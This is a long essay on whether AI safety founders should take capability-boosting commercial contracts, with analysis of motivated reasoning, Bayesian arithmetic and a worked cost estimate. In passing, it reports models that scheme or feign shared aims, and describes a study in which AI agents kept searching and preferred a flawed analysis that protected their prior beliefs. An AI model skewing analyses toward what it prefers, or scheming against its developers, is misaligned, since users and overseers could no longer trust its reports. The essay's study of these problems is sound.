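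Customers will want products that reduce serious risk if they would suffer the harm themselves and can see whether the product prevented it. A bank that buys protection against data leaks meets both conditions fairly well. But a catastrophe caused by AI would mostly harm people who aren't customers, and it might not come for years. BlueDot concedes that markets are terrible at pricing safety. Manifund lists ways to make money while doing harm, including selling addictive products and pushing costs onto outsiders. Kat Woods, who advises people on AI safety careers, objects that going fast in the wrong direction doesn't matter, in a passage quoted in *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?*

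BlueDot replies that grants distort research too, because researchers chase prestigious publications and try to please grantmakers. That is a fair criticism of grants, but it doesn't make customers good judges of safety.

*Why AI Safety should be for-profit?* has a better reply, which is that the law can make companies pay for harm, giving them a selfish reason to buy safety. Cybersecurity became a large industry as breaches became expensive. When xAI's chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of real people, including children, the company restricted image generation only after California's attorney general opened an investigation. Legal pressure works for harm that has already happened and that somebody can sue over. But companies would have to prevent the worst risks from AI before anybody had seen them happen, which is one of Hobbhahn's reasons for wanting safety-minded people to start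 these companies.

Suppose an independent tester finds that a new version of a monitor misses more dangerous failures. Customers provide a check on safety if they complain or leave, but not if they renew because the new version raises fewer false alarms. Our founders would learn even less about safety from a renewal, since a developer renews a contract for training environments when its models have become more capable.

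### Safety research needs the scale that only capital buys

Hobbhahn wants investors to help pay for the computing that automated safety research needs. BlueDot puts venture capital in AI at about $190 billion in 2025. One company, Flapping Airplanes, raised $180 million in a single round, which is comparable to what some of the largest AI safety grantmakers give in a year. Donor funding can also disappear. According to *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?*, the FTX Future Fund gave about $32 million to AI safety projects in six months and then collapsed in 2022.

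The argument holds if more money would produce more safety research, donors can't or won't provide it, and investors will provide it without changing what the research is for. Hobbhahn himself was cautious about whether money would help yet. In January 2026 he thought automated safety research still needed too much human intervention to scale well with computing power, although it scaled much further than it had a year earlier.

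Carol offers a rough calculation in favour of companies. Tax relief makes a donated dollar go about 59% further, since a donor who pays tax at 37% gives money from before tax (1 / (1 − 0.37) ≈ 1.59). Carol considers an extra 10% chance of growing tenfold to be worth far more than that. On average, such a chance multiplies a firm's size by

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9,

which is better than 1.59, but not by a lot. If growing tenfold also halved the share of the firm's effort that went to safety, its safety effort would on average grow only by a factor of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4, and the charity would come out ahead.

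Some people have looked for ways to take investors' money without taking on their goals. In the debate about "net positive" start-ups, a commenter suggested selling somebody an option to buy the company for $1 billion, so that its owners would gain nothing from growth beyond that point. OpenAI had tried capping its investors' returns, but the commenter thought this had the opposite effect, because a company whose investors can earn at most 100 times their stake has a reason to try strategies that would return far more than that if they worked.

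The link about donors may be weakening. In a personal reply to Carol, a grantmaker at the philanthropic adviser Longview thought that donations could become abundant, and that the next few years might be the easiest time in history to start an ambitious non-profit. Carol's own post expects a wave of donations from people who made money at Anthropic and OpenAI. Such a wave looks plausible, since *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic's share offering in November 2026 raised more than $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. It would support the argument that commercial success pays for safety later, but weaken the argument that safety researchers must turn to investors now.

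Carol replied that grantmakers may be short of good projects, or afraid of funding harmful ones, and that more money wouldn't solve either problem. A colleague at Manifund described waiting weeks or months while each of two funders asked why the other wasn't paying.

A firm can test whether it needs investors' money for its research by writing a proposal with a budget and taking it to donors first. If donors turn it down or can't decide in time, and investors then fund the same research, the firm did need the investors' money. Investors who agree only after the firm has turned the plan into something that sells have funded a different project.

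### One must be at the frontier to study or influence it

In 2019 Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and now head of Anthropic, told the journalist Karen Hao that safety research needed a language model strong enough to hold a meaningful conversation about human values (quoted by Ngo from Hao's book *Empire of AI*). The general argument is that some dangerous behaviour appears only in the most capable models, and that a company that trains them can study it sooner and more closely than outsiders can. Its supporters expect the company to find remedies that rivals or governments adopt, and expect those remedies to do more good than one more competitor at the frontier does harm.

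Events have supported the claim that some dangerous behaviour can be studied properly only in advanced models. Hobbhahn notes that since late 2024 researchers have seen early forms of failures that were previously theoretical, including models that scheme or pretend to share their developers' aims. Nobody could have studied these failures properly in the models of 2019. However, Apollo tests advanced models for such behaviour without being a frontier developer, so access to other companies' models may be enough for much of the work.

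Ngo objects that safety researchers ended up building what they had meant to study. At OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, people with safety motives helped scale up language models and then made them into usable chatbots by training them on human ratings of their answers. He thinks a far-sighted person who cared only about capabilities would have done much the same. A defender can reply that somebody had to develop ways of making models follow instructions, and that it was better to start early. That may be right, but the same argument would justify almost any work that makes a model more useful.

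Other critics argue that frontier companies end up maximising profit whatever their founders intend. Training the most capable models costs so much that only investors and the owners of huge data centres can pay for it. They expect a return, and they can take their money and chips to a rival if a company holds back for safety. Companies that hold back therefore fall behind, and a company that stayed at the frontier to influence the others would gradually come to behave like them. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which more than 1,000 people signed in November 2026, makes the related charge that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it first.

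"Whatever their founders intend" is probably too strong. According to Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic's founders will largely run the company indefinitely through a special class of share, so investors can't simply replace them. *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?* points out that Anthropic also refused a demand from the US Secretary of War to remove safeguards, with a $200 million contract at stake. The government threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, which could have cost it more than the contract.

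But control over investors doesn't remove the pressure from competitors. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic told investors it would lose to its rivals unless it achieved recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors. The company also said it would not slow down on its own.

One way to test the argument that safety work requires being at the frontier is to ask the company for a safety result that it could have obtained only with its own newest model, and that a rival then adopted. If outsiders with access could have found the same thing, or if only the company's own products benefited, being at the frontier wasn't necessary for safety.

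### Someone less careful would do it otherwise

A firm might argue that if it turns down a contract for training environments, the developer may buy them from a supplier that never thinks about safety. Hobbhahn uses a similar argument for a better purpose. He thinks companies that care only about profit would make much worse safety products because they would lack experienced people and a clear idea of the dangers ahead.

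The founders' argument holds only if another vendor would do the work about as soon and about as well, but less carefully. Their firm's work would also have to replace that vendor's rather than add to it. This is quite likely in a crowded market, where a developer turned down by one vendor can sign with another within weeks.

In a new market, somebody else is less likely to do the harmful thing soon if a firm declines to. BlueDot points out that profitable gaps can stay open for years, and gives the example of online payments, which had existed since the 1990s but which nobody made really easy for programmers until Stripe, founded in 2010. BlueDot uses this example to encourage people to start safety companies, since nobody else may do it, but it is an equally good reason to doubt that somebody else would soon do the harmful thing. A firm may be right to expect that others would supply its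 training environments at once and that nobody would supply its safety tools for years, but it needs separate evidence for each claim.

If safety researchers are hard to replace when they build monitors, as Hobbhahn believes, they may also be hard to replace when they build training environments. Their environments would then make models more capable than a rival's would have.

Ngo describes how the argument can fail for a whole group at once. He expects that the team that launched ChatGPT reasoned that somebody else would release something similar. But the people most likely to do so were other researchers with safety motives, who were reasoning the same way. Each may have been right about what the others would do, and together they brought about what they all feared. The founders can reply that most of their competitors lack such motives and would go ahead regardless, which is a good reply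 if they have checked who their competitors are.

Restraint is also easy to overlook. A researcher commenting under Ngo's essay said that in early 2023 their group discussed several obvious ways to make language models more capable, wrote nothing about them, and moved on to other work. The group got almost no credit and had trouble keeping staff and raising money. A founder sees the firms that went ahead but few of those that held back, so "everybody is doing it" will seem truer than it is.

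*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) remarks that one can be the best of the alternatives and still fall short of what the situation demands, so being more careful than the alternative may not be enough either.

The founders can ask the developer who else could deliver the same environments this quarter. If a comparable vendor is ready at a similar price, the founders' refusal would change little. If the developer offers to wait for the founders, or to pay them well above the usual rate, they are probably hard to replace. A very generous offer is some evidence against the argument that refusing would change little, although it also makes the founders want to believe that argument.

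### Early release lets society adapt

Paul Christiano, who worked on safety at OpenAI, gave a version of this argument when he defended research on training models with human ratings. In a passage that Ngo quotes, he wrote that without such training, people would underestimate AI for longer, and progress would be faster and more abrupt once they realised their mistake. People in the field call this build-up of unused potential an "overhang". Christiano was defending a research method, but the same reasoning can support selling products early.

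For a release to help people prepare for more capable systems, it has to show them something they didn't know, and they have to respond with better defences, new rules or changed habits before those systems arrive. The release must also not bring those systems forward by more than the time people gained.

A good example is Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos, a model that was unusually good at hacking. *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?* notes that Anthropic first gave it to a small group of trusted partners so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers exploited them. Here it is clear who was adapting, and to what. But this is an argument for giving defenders a head start, which brings in less revenue than selling a model to everybody as soon as possible and is not an argument for doing so.

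Whatever alerts the public to AI will also alert investors. Ngo counts the launch of ChatGPT among the events that most accelerated AI, because it drew many billions of dollars into the field. Christiano answers that heavy spending now leaves less room for a sudden jump later. He would rather the first transformative AI systems cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion. Ngo finds this argument hard to accept, since early progress usually allows more progress afterwards. He adds that no outcome could refute it, because one can always imagine a worse history in which the release came later.

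A company can avoid that problem by saying before the release who will adapt and how. For example, it might predict that banks will repair a certain class of software flaw, or that schools will change how they set exams. If they have done so by the time comparable models are widely available, the release did some good. Greater public awareness alone does not show that anybody is safer.

### When one reason replaces another

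Founders often give several of these arguments at once, and four reasons feel much safer than one, but some of the arguments rest on the same assumption and fail together if it is false. The arguments about the safety budget and capital both assume that the founders will spend money on safety once they have it. The arguments about skills and customers both assume that customers' problems resemble the dangerous problems. Other arguments can't be combined. As Carol concedes, a start-up that lives on investors' money and sells nothing gets no reality check from revenue.

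Arguments can also undermine each other when different people use them. Suppose that AI progress depends on algorithms, investment and chips, and is limited by whichever is scarcest. Somebody who improves algorithms can argue that this does little harm because a shortage of chips will hold progress back anyway. That argument fails if somebody else eases the shortage. Ngo describes people in AI safety defending faster progress on one input after another, each time assuming that something else would remain scarce, and calls this a "bottleneck of the gaps". One of his examples is the investment firm Situational Awareness, which put $400 million into relieving a bottleneck in chip production. Ngo is inferring motives from a pattern, which can't establish that any particular person was rationalising, but the arguments can't all be right.

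Founders also change their reasons over time. Say they take the contract because it will enlarge the safety budget. A year later the budget hasn't grown, and they say the work is teaching the team useful skills. Six months after that, the researchers have reused nothing, and the founders say a less careful vendor would have taken the contract anyway. Nobody has lied, and the latest reason may be true. But the firm has spent eighteen months on work for reasons that turned out to be wrong, and it has learned nothing about whether a less careful vendor would have taken the contract, because it never asked the developer who else could do the job.

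The founders should therefore treat a replacement reason as a new claim, with its own evidence, distinguishing observation and date. They should also record that the old reason failed. If they would not have signed the original contract for the new reason alone, they need to say what has changed since.

This gets harder the longer they wait. *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?* quotes an older comment in which Hobbhahn warned of a "rationalization spree" that leaves a company in "nasty path dependencies". By the time our founders reach their third reason, they have hired people to build environments and need the contract to pay them, so leaving it is far harder than refusing it would have been.

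Finding a new reason isn't always a bad sign. A firm may take a contract for the money and then learn something from the work, and BlueDot is right that some missions deserve to change. Timing is a useful clue, because founders who notice the new skills while the budget is still growing as planned have less need of them as a justification than founders who go looking for them after it has stalled.

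Ngo proposes that people publicly state which beliefs a decision depends on, then admit it if events disprove those beliefs, or announce it if they change their minds. He wants them to do this in their own names, because nobody in particular has to answer for a group statement.

| Argument | Weakest link | Distinguishing observation |
|---|---|---|
| Growth will enlarge the safety budget | The founders spend the surplus on safety | More people do safety work that no customer pays for |
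| Commercial work teaches skills that transfer | What works on customers' problems also works on dangerous ones | The commercial tool, unchanged, catches more planted deception than one built for the purpose in the same time |
| Customers provide a reality check | Customers want what reduces serious risk | Customers object when an independent test finds the product less safe |
| Safety research needs the scale that only capital buys | Donors won't pay, and investors will pay for the same research | Donors turn down a costed proposal and investors fund it unchanged |
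| One must be at the frontier to study or influence it | The research needs the company's own frontier model | A rival adopts a safety result that only the company's newest model made possible |
| Someone less careful would do it otherwise | The firm's work replaces a rival's instead of adding to it | A comparable vendor is ready to deliver this quarter at a similar price |
| Early release lets society adapt | People adapt faster than the release speeds up AI | A defence named beforehand is in place before comparable models are widely available |

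## Why a convincing argument is weak evidence

Suppose the founders of the 20-person firm write a memo arguing that the contract for training environments will be good for safety. A board member reads it closely, finds no mistake and is persuaded. How much this should raise the board member's confidence depends on how often the founders would have written an equally persuasive memo for a contract that did no good, and nobody can learn that by reading the memo.

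### What Bayes' rule implies

Bayes' rule is the standard way to calculate how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. Call an option "good" if it really helps safety and "bad" if it doesn't. The chance that an option is good, once someone has made a convincing case for it, is

*P*(good | convincing) = *P*(good) × *P*(convincing | good) / [*P*(good) × *P*(convincing | good) + *P*(bad) × *P*(convincing | bad)].

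The vertical bar means "given", so *P*(convincing | bad) is the chance that the team makes a convincing case for an option if the option is bad.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 300 of every 1,000 options like this contract help safety. A team that wants the money produces a convincing case for 95% of those 300 and for 80% of the other 700. The board therefore hears 285 convincing cases for good options and 560 for bad ones, so hearing a convincing case raises the chance that an option helps safety only from 30% to about 34% (285/845).

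A team with nothing to gain might also make a convincing case for 95% of the good options, but for only 20% of the bad ones. The board would then hear 285 convincing cases for good options and 140 for bad ones, so the chance that an option with a convincing case is good would rise to about 67%. The same memo would raise that chance by 37 percentage points if it came from a disinterested team, but by only 4 if it came from a motivated one.

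Nobody knows the real share of such options that help safety, so it is worth trying other values:

| Share of options that help safety | Chance after a convincing case from a motivated team | Chance after a convincing case from a disinterested team |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 35% |
| 30% | 34% | 67% |
| 70% | 73% | 92% |

When the team is motivated, a reader's answer depends almost entirely on the share they started with. Two board members who start at 10% and 70% will still be about 60 points apart after reading the memo. Discussing its wording might not narrow that gap, so they would do better to discuss how often contracts like this have worked out.

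A motivated team's failure to make a case is much more informative than its success. In the example, the founders fail to make a case for 15 of the good options and 140 of the bad ones, so when they fail, the chance that an option is good falls from 30% to about 10%. A contract probably won't help safety if people who badly want it can't explain how it would.

### How a search produces good arguments for bad options

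The founders don't have to be dishonest to make a convincing case for 80% of bad options. They only have to keep looking. Suppose that any single argument for a bad contract has a 20% chance of turning out convincing. A disinterested team tries one and stops if it fails. A motivated team tries seven, perhaps one for each of the common arguments that revenue now means more safety later. If the tries are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

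1 − 0.8⁷ ≈ 79%.

Searching does much less for good options, because the first argument usually works.

Real arguments aren't independent, since several rest on the same assumptions. If seven arguments amounted to only four independent tries, the founders would find a convincing case for 59% of bad options, and hearing one would raise the board's estimate from 30% to about 41%. But founders can also get more tries by varying each argument, for example by choosing a different rival for comparison or counting the benefits over a longer period.

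Of the arguments the founders tried, the board sees only the one that worked. Kunda argued that before people accept a conclusion they want, they need a case that could persuade a dispassionate observer. If she was right, the founders have already tested on themselves whether their memo is persuasive, and a board member who asks the same question is repeating a test the memo has passed.

A careful reader can still catch a wrong figure or a step that doesn't follow, but most steps in a long-run safety argument are estimates, such as how likely a rival is to take the contract instead. Founders may distort these estimates too. Little's *The Distortion of Related Beliefs* models people who have a preferred answer to one core question and want only to be accurate about everything else. They may still distort their other beliefs to keep them consistent with that answer. A founder who wants to believe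 that the firm makes AI safer could sincerely come to think that training models on spreadsheet tasks hardly makes them more capable.

Small distortions add up over the steps of an argument. If an argument has five steps, each with an independent 70% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 17%. Overestimating each step by seven percentage points raises that figure to 27%. *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, a post by a former brain scientist who now works on AI alignment, argues that in debates on AI risk in general, the modest effects researchers measure on single tasks can compound because the problems are complex.

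Committing to a single explanation may make things worse. *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (Qiao, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants saw a coloured ball and judged how likely it was to have come from urn X rather than urn Y. The urns stood on one of two carts, and participants didn't know which. The carts held different mixtures of balls, so the same colour could point to X on one cart and to Y on the other. In some rounds, participants earned more if the urn was X.

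More than 60% of participants weighed both possible carts, and the extra money raised their estimate for X by only 0.5 points. About 17% picked whichever cart best fitted the ball and ignored the other, and the money raised their estimate by 8.4 points. Qiao suggests that a slight preference can make someone in this second group switch from one cart to the other, which changes their answer a lot. The evidence for that mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the difference between the groups. The effect should have been largest when both carts fitted the ball about equally well. The estimates pointed that way but were not statistically significant.

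People who write memos in favour of a contract usually give only one explanation for what happened. They may attribute a renewal to the founders' care about safety and leave out the more ordinary explanation that the environments worked.

### The unbiased reasoner who reaches the same conclusions

The political scientist Andrew Little proved that, under certain assumptions, comparing how people react to welcome and unwelcome news cannot show whether they are biased. Under those assumptions, the board couldn't test the founders for bias by showing them one study suggesting that skills transfer from commercial work and another suggesting that they don't, then seeing whether they accept the welcome study more readily.

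His model describes people who want their beliefs to be accurate but also find some beliefs more pleasant than others. As Little (2022), in *Information Theory and Biased Beliefs*, sets it out, let *qᵢ* be the probability that an unbiased person would give to possibility *i*, and *vᵢ* how much the biased person likes believing it. The biased person's probability is then

*pᵢ* = *qᵢ* e^(*vᵢ*) / Σⱼ *qⱼ* e^(*vⱼ*).

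In words, each possibility is worth its proper probability times a factor that grows with its appeal, and the division makes the probabilities add up to one. With only two possibilities, good and bad, it is simpler to use odds:

odds of good after the news = starting odds × strength of the news × *w*.

The strength of the news is how many times more likely the news is if the contract is good than if it is bad. The wish factor *w* is e raised to the difference in appeal between the two possibilities.

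Suppose the evidence supports a 30% chance that the contract is good, or odds of 3 to 7, but the founders triple those odds because they want it to be good. They start at 9 to 7, or 56%. They then read a study that is twice as likely to appear if the contract is good, and move to 18 to 7, or 72%. A colleague with no interest in the money who happened to start at 56% would also move to 72% after reading the study. Since the order of multiplication doesn't matter, the founders and the colleague will agree after every later piece of news, good or bad.

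This colleague is what *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent* calls a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", an unbiased reasoner who starts from different prior beliefs and reaches the same conclusions. Everyone whose bias fits the paper's model has such an equivalent. *Coherent Distorted Beliefs* (2023) reaches a related result for a wider class of distortions, in which the reasoner behaves as if they had received private information. It is hard for a board to tell this kind of distortion from real private information, because founders often do know things about their business that the board doesn't.

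Dismissing a bad result therefore doesn't prove that the founders were biased. But they can't clear themselves by showing that their conclusion follows from their assumptions by Bayes' rule, because a biased team could always do that too.

Differences in trust cause the same difficulty. Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, point out that someone who dismisses a scientific report on climate change may want to go on doubting, or may simply distrust scientists. The difference matters because a source they trust could persuade someone who distrusts scientists, but someone who wants to doubt needs a different motive. A founder who dismisses a rival laboratory's study might be doing so for either reason. The board could get some evidence of which by showing the founder a similar result from a laboratory the founder respects.

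Little's result depends on three assumptions:

- The strength of the wish stays the same whatever evidence arrives.
- People read and remember the evidence correctly, so the wish adds weight to a conclusion without changing what they think the evidence was.
- People trade accuracy against pleasantness in a particular mathematical way. Little measures inaccuracy by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.

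Real people violate at least some of the assumptions in Little's model. Under that model, the estimates that Thaler's participants gave would already have reflected their wishes, so they would have had no further reason to trust welcome messages more than unwelcome ones, but they still trusted the welcome ones more.

The result also concerns how people react to news, so the board can still ask about the founders' starting estimate. An unbiased colleague who started at 56% should have a reason, such as similar contracts that worked out well. If the founders can't give a reason for starting so much higher than the record of similar firms suggests, the board should start from that record.

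### Does the order of the evidence matter?

An unbiased reasoner reaches the same final belief whatever order the evidence arrives in, even if one fact changes the meaning of another, as long as they end up knowing both. But someone who picks up a motive halfway through may treat later evidence differently. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, used this difference to build a test for motivated reasoning that works with realistic information.

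The researchers first asked 1,500 American Democrats and Republicans about six real ballot proposals, such as ranked-choice voting in Colorado. Each proposal had supporters and opponents in both parties, so the researchers could truthfully show either Democrats in favour and Republicans against, or the reverse. Participants also read a short reason for or against the proposal, either before or after seeing the politicians' positions.

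Several results could reflect either motivated reasoning or a sincere belief that one's own party tends to be right. Participants found a reason about 10 points more persuasive, on a 100-point scale, when it agreed with what they already thought. They were also about 12 points more likely to say they would vote for the proposal when their own party favoured it. If party loyalty had distorted how people read the reasons, the party's position would have mattered more when they learned it before reading the reasons. It mattered 0.8 points less, which was not statistically significant, and the data rule out an increase of more than about one point.

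A second experiment, with about 1,500 other people and three of the proposals, gave a different result. Participants wrote an argument for or against each proposal and could earn a bonus if it was more persuasive than someone else's. The researchers assigned sides at random, telling some participants their side before they read four pieces of information and the rest afterwards.

Among participants who learned their side afterwards, those who had argued for a proposal ended up 7.1 points more likely to support it than those who had argued against it. The gap was 4.7 points larger, at nearly 12, when participants knew their side from the start. All participants had read the same kind of information, so unbiased readers would have shown no such difference.

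How this happened is less certain. About half of the extra gap opened while people were reading, which suggests that they gave more weight to information that helped their argument, but this analysis was not planned. The researchers found no clear sign that people remembered the helpful information better. Some of the extra gap may also have arisen because people who learned their side early shifted twice, once when they learned it and again when they wrote.

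Founders resemble the people who knew their side from the start. They usually know what a contract is worth before they look at its effect on safety, and they spend months arguing for it to investors, recruits and their own staff. This is a reason to have someone judge the safety case before hearing the price. Party loyalty alone had no such effect on how people read, so having a side may matter less than having to argue for it.

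The order test can't show whether a particular team is biased, because it compares averages across many people who saw information in different orders, and a company makes its decision only once. The test also misses any bias that affects only the starting belief. Little and Nunnari concede that such bias is nearly impossible to detect by any method, because it leads to exactly the same reactions as an honest difference of opinion.

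Another approach is to look at how long people keep searching and when they stop. Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, tried this on four AI agents. The paper uses "motivated reasoning" to mean analysis that protects what an agent already believes. Each agent analysed 20,000 invented health records to find out whether something caused throat cancer. The numbers were always the same, but the suspected cause was labelled as alcohol in some runs and as COVID-19 vaccination in others. Before the analysis, all four agents thought alcohol was the more likely cause.

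In these data the cause was harmful, and the correct analysis showed it. After finding that analysis, Claude Opus 4.8 ran an average of 1.1 more commands when the cause was labelled alcohol and 4.5 when it was labelled vaccination. It ended up preferring a flawed analysis that made the harm look smaller in 66% of the vaccination runs, compared with 6% of the alcohol runs.

Claude might have had an honest reason to analyse vaccines differently, so Yang built a second dataset in which the cause was harmless and the same flawed analysis made it look harmful. An agent that honestly thought this analysis was right for vaccines should have kept using it for vaccines, but none did. Two agents, GLM-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, preferred it in 20% and 12% of the alcohol runs, and Claude dropped it altogether. Three of the four agents also searched longer under the alcohol label, though the difference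 was small for Claude and GLM-5.2. GPT-5.6 Sol never preferred the flawed analysis in either dataset. Yang calls the evidence for motivated reasoning suggestive, which seems right, since the clearest reversals came from some of the agents in one of the three subjects tested.

Yang could see all this only because the agents' commands were recorded. A finished memo doesn't show the search that led to it. If the founders commissioned a second study of transfer, the board should want to know whether they did so because the first was unclear or because they disliked its result.

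### Why this trade is unusually hard to judge

Bias in a starting belief does limited harm when evidence comes quickly, because people with different wishes converge as they learn more. But evidence about long-run safety comes slowly. Suppose the firm reviews the contract once a year, and would leave if the chance that it helps safety fell below 20%. Each review finds disappointing results that are twice as likely if the contract doesn't help safety as if it does. Someone who started at 30% would be at 18% after one review and would leave. The founders, who started at 56%, would go to 39%, then 24%, then 14%, and would leave after the third review, when the firm had spent two more years building training environments.

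Even that is optimistic, because it assumes that the reviews are informative. To know whether the contract helped, the founders would have to compare what happened with what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe. OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 is an example. The directors of the non-profit that controlled the company dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, apparently in part over safety. About 700 of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, the directors reinstated him, and some of the researchers most concerned with safety eventually left to start competing companies. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) suggests that OpenAI may well have become less safe as a result. This is plausible, but checking it would require knowing what OpenAI would have done if the directors had not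 dismissed Altman.

Safety also has no agreed unit. A firm can count the dangerous failures its monitors catch, the papers it publishes, the researchers it employs or the developers who follow its advice, and nobody knows how many papers are worth one prevented disaster. Founders can therefore search again, this time among the results, for a measure that makes a contract look good. If a useless contract has a 20% chance of looking good on any one measure, it has a 67% chance of looking good on at least one of five independent measures.

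People seem to reason better when the facts are clear and they know whom to hold responsible. Onishi (2026), in *Little Room for Motivated Reasoning?*, studied the British "Partygate" scandal over gatherings in government offices during COVID-19 lockdowns. After a video of it came out unexpectedly during a national survey, even supporters of the governing party rated the government lower. Founders who trade safety work for revenue are unlikely ever to face evidence that clear. If AI systems turn out to be more dangerous in five years, hundreds of companies will have contributed, and each can blame the others.

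### The objection that everyone has a motive

Some people object to any charge of motivated reasoning. Such charges are easy to make, because almost everybody has some interest in what they believe. The same charges apply equally to the accusers. They also don't refute an argument, which can be sound whatever the motives of the person making it.

It is easy to accuse founders of motivated reasoning just because somebody stands to gain. Critics could say this of nearly every company, whether or not its founders had reasoned well, so the board learns almost nothing from hearing it. Evidence about how the founders reached their decision is harder to get but more useful. For instance, the board could learn that they had dropped three earlier arguments for the same contract, or had stopped testing as soon as a test went their way.

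The charge does apply to critics and safety charities. A charity that raises money by warning of an AI catastrophe would probably lose donations if it said the danger was small. Some of its staff could earn more at an AI company, which may give them a reason to play down the danger, but their reputations and friendships may still depend on the alarm being justified. *AI safety needs startups* says that research directions, careers and whole organisations can last for years by persuading grantmakers and fellow researchers of a thesis. Little and Nunnari suspect that people who often argue about politics, such as activists and politicians, are more prone to motivated reasoning than ordinary voters. They haven't tested this, but if true, it would be a reason to worry about campaigners as well as founders.

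Suppose a charity is as motivated to oppose the contract as the founders are to support it, and makes a convincing case against 95% of bad options and 80% of good ones. If the two sides' successes are independent, a board that hears a convincing case from each should return to its initial estimate of 30%. It would be wrong to discount the founders' memo but not the charity's.

The two sides' motives may not be equally strong. The board can ask what each side would lose by changing its mind, and whether it held its view before its income depended on that view. If so, that is some evidence that money didn't create the view, though money can still lead people to keep a view after the evidence has turned against it.

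The strongest part of the objection is that a motive does not refute an argument, and the arithmetic supports this. In the example, learning that the team is motivated lowers the chance that the contract is good from 67% to 34%, which is still above the 30% the board would have assigned if it had never seen the memo.

A charge of motivated reasoning is a reason to give less weight to how convincing an argument is, and to ask for evidence that would be hard to produce if the argument were false. A valid mathematical proof is the extreme case, because nobody can produce one for a false theorem, however much they want to, and readers who can check it needn't care who wrote it. Few business decisions have evidence that firm, but some evidence comes closer than a memo. Suppose the firm could run a trial of transfer that 60% of good contracts would pass and only 10% of bad ones. If 300 of 1,000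 options were good, 180 good ones and 70 bad ones would pass. A pass would raise the chance that a contract was good from 30% to 72%, however badly the founders wanted the contract, provided that they ran the trial once and reported the result either way.

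## Putting the trade into numbers: a worked example

Once the founders have named the arguments they rely on, they can turn them into an estimate. Most of the inputs will be guesses, so the result can't settle whether to sign. But the board can ask why the founders put transfer at 0.3 and not 0.1, and that question is easier to argue about than whether a memo is persuasive.

The unit is the researcher-year, which is one person doing safety work for a year. In that unit,

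net gain = (profit ÷ cost per researcher-year) × share promised to safety × chance of keeping the promise × value of later work relative to work now + transfer − work given up − harm from added capability.

All the figures for the firm are invented:

- The contract takes 6 of the 20 researchers for two years, so the firm gives up 12 researcher-years.
- It earns $8 million after costs. The six salaries don't count as costs here, because the firm would pay them anyway.
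- A researcher-year costs $400,000, so the profit could pay for 20.
- The founders promise 80% of the profit to safety and see a 75% chance of keeping the promise.
- They value a year of later work at 0.8 of a year now, because some of it may come too late.
- They count each year on the contract as 0.3 of a year of safety research, for what the six will learn.
- They set the harm from making the developer's models more capable at 2 researcher-years.

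The money then buys 20 × 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.8 = 9.6 researcher-years, and transfer adds 0.3 × 12 = 3.6. The net gain is

9.6 + 3.6 − 12 − 2 = −0.8.

On these figures the contract does slightly more harm than good. Now suppose the founders feel a little more hopeful and raise the share, the chance, the later value and the transfer by a tenth each. The share becomes 0.88, the chance 0.825, the later value 0.88 and the transfer 0.33, and the net gain is

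12.8 + 4.0 − 12 − 2 ≈ +2.7.

A board member would struggle to object to any one of these changes, since nobody can estimate transfer precisely enough to tell 0.33 from 0.3. Together, the changes turn a small loss into a respectable gain. Three of the four inputs are multiplied together, so raising each by 10% raises their product by 33%. The sellers' agents in the valuation experiments overvalued their company by at least 18%. If the founders were 18% too optimistic about all four inputs, they would get +6.0.

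### How wrong would each guess have to be?

The break-even value of an input is where the net gain is zero if the other inputs stay fixed. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance examples of appraisal calculations*, which British officials use to assess public spending, covers these in a chapter on "switching values". The table also gives a wider range for each uncertain input.

| Input | Founders' figure | Break-even | Plausible range | Net gain across that range |
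|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of keeping the promise | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.5 to 0.9 | −4.0 to +1.1 |
| Value of later work | 0.8 | 0.87 | 0.4 to 1.2 | −5.6 to +4.0 |
| Transfer | 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.1 to 0.5 | −3.2 to +1.6 |
| Harm (researcher-years) | 2 | 1.2 | 0 to 8 | +1.2 to −6.8 |

Each of the four inputs has a break-even value inside its range, so any one of them could change the answer by itself. The founders should spend their time on whichever input they can learn most about before signing.

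In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked how well 16 companies had kept their promises. They split eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and looked for public evidence that the companies had done them by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, and the highest, OpenAI's, was 83%. Companies got no credit for work they hadn't made public, so 53% probably understates how much they did, but it is still a reason not to assume that a promise will be kept. If the founders used 53% as the chance that the promise is kept, the net gain would be −3.6, and at 83% it would be barely positive.

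In 2023, OpenAI publicly committed 20% of its computing power to research on controlling the most dangerous kind of AI. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites sources who say the research team never received it. Quartz reported that, according to one person, the company had never made clear whether the promise meant 20% in each of four years or 5% a year. Our founders' promise of "80% of profit" is similarly unclear until they say which year's profit they mean, when they will spend it, and what counts as safety work.

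The value of later work depends partly on when dangerous AI arrives. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) argues that if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, safety work will probably be short of skilled people rather than money. In that case the founders would be trading scarce staff time for more plentiful money, and they should set the value of later work well below 0.8. If automation comes around 2035, there is more time to hire and train people, and money can buy more safety work. So founders who tell investors that transformative AI is two years away can't consistently tell their board that money will buy good safety research in year three.

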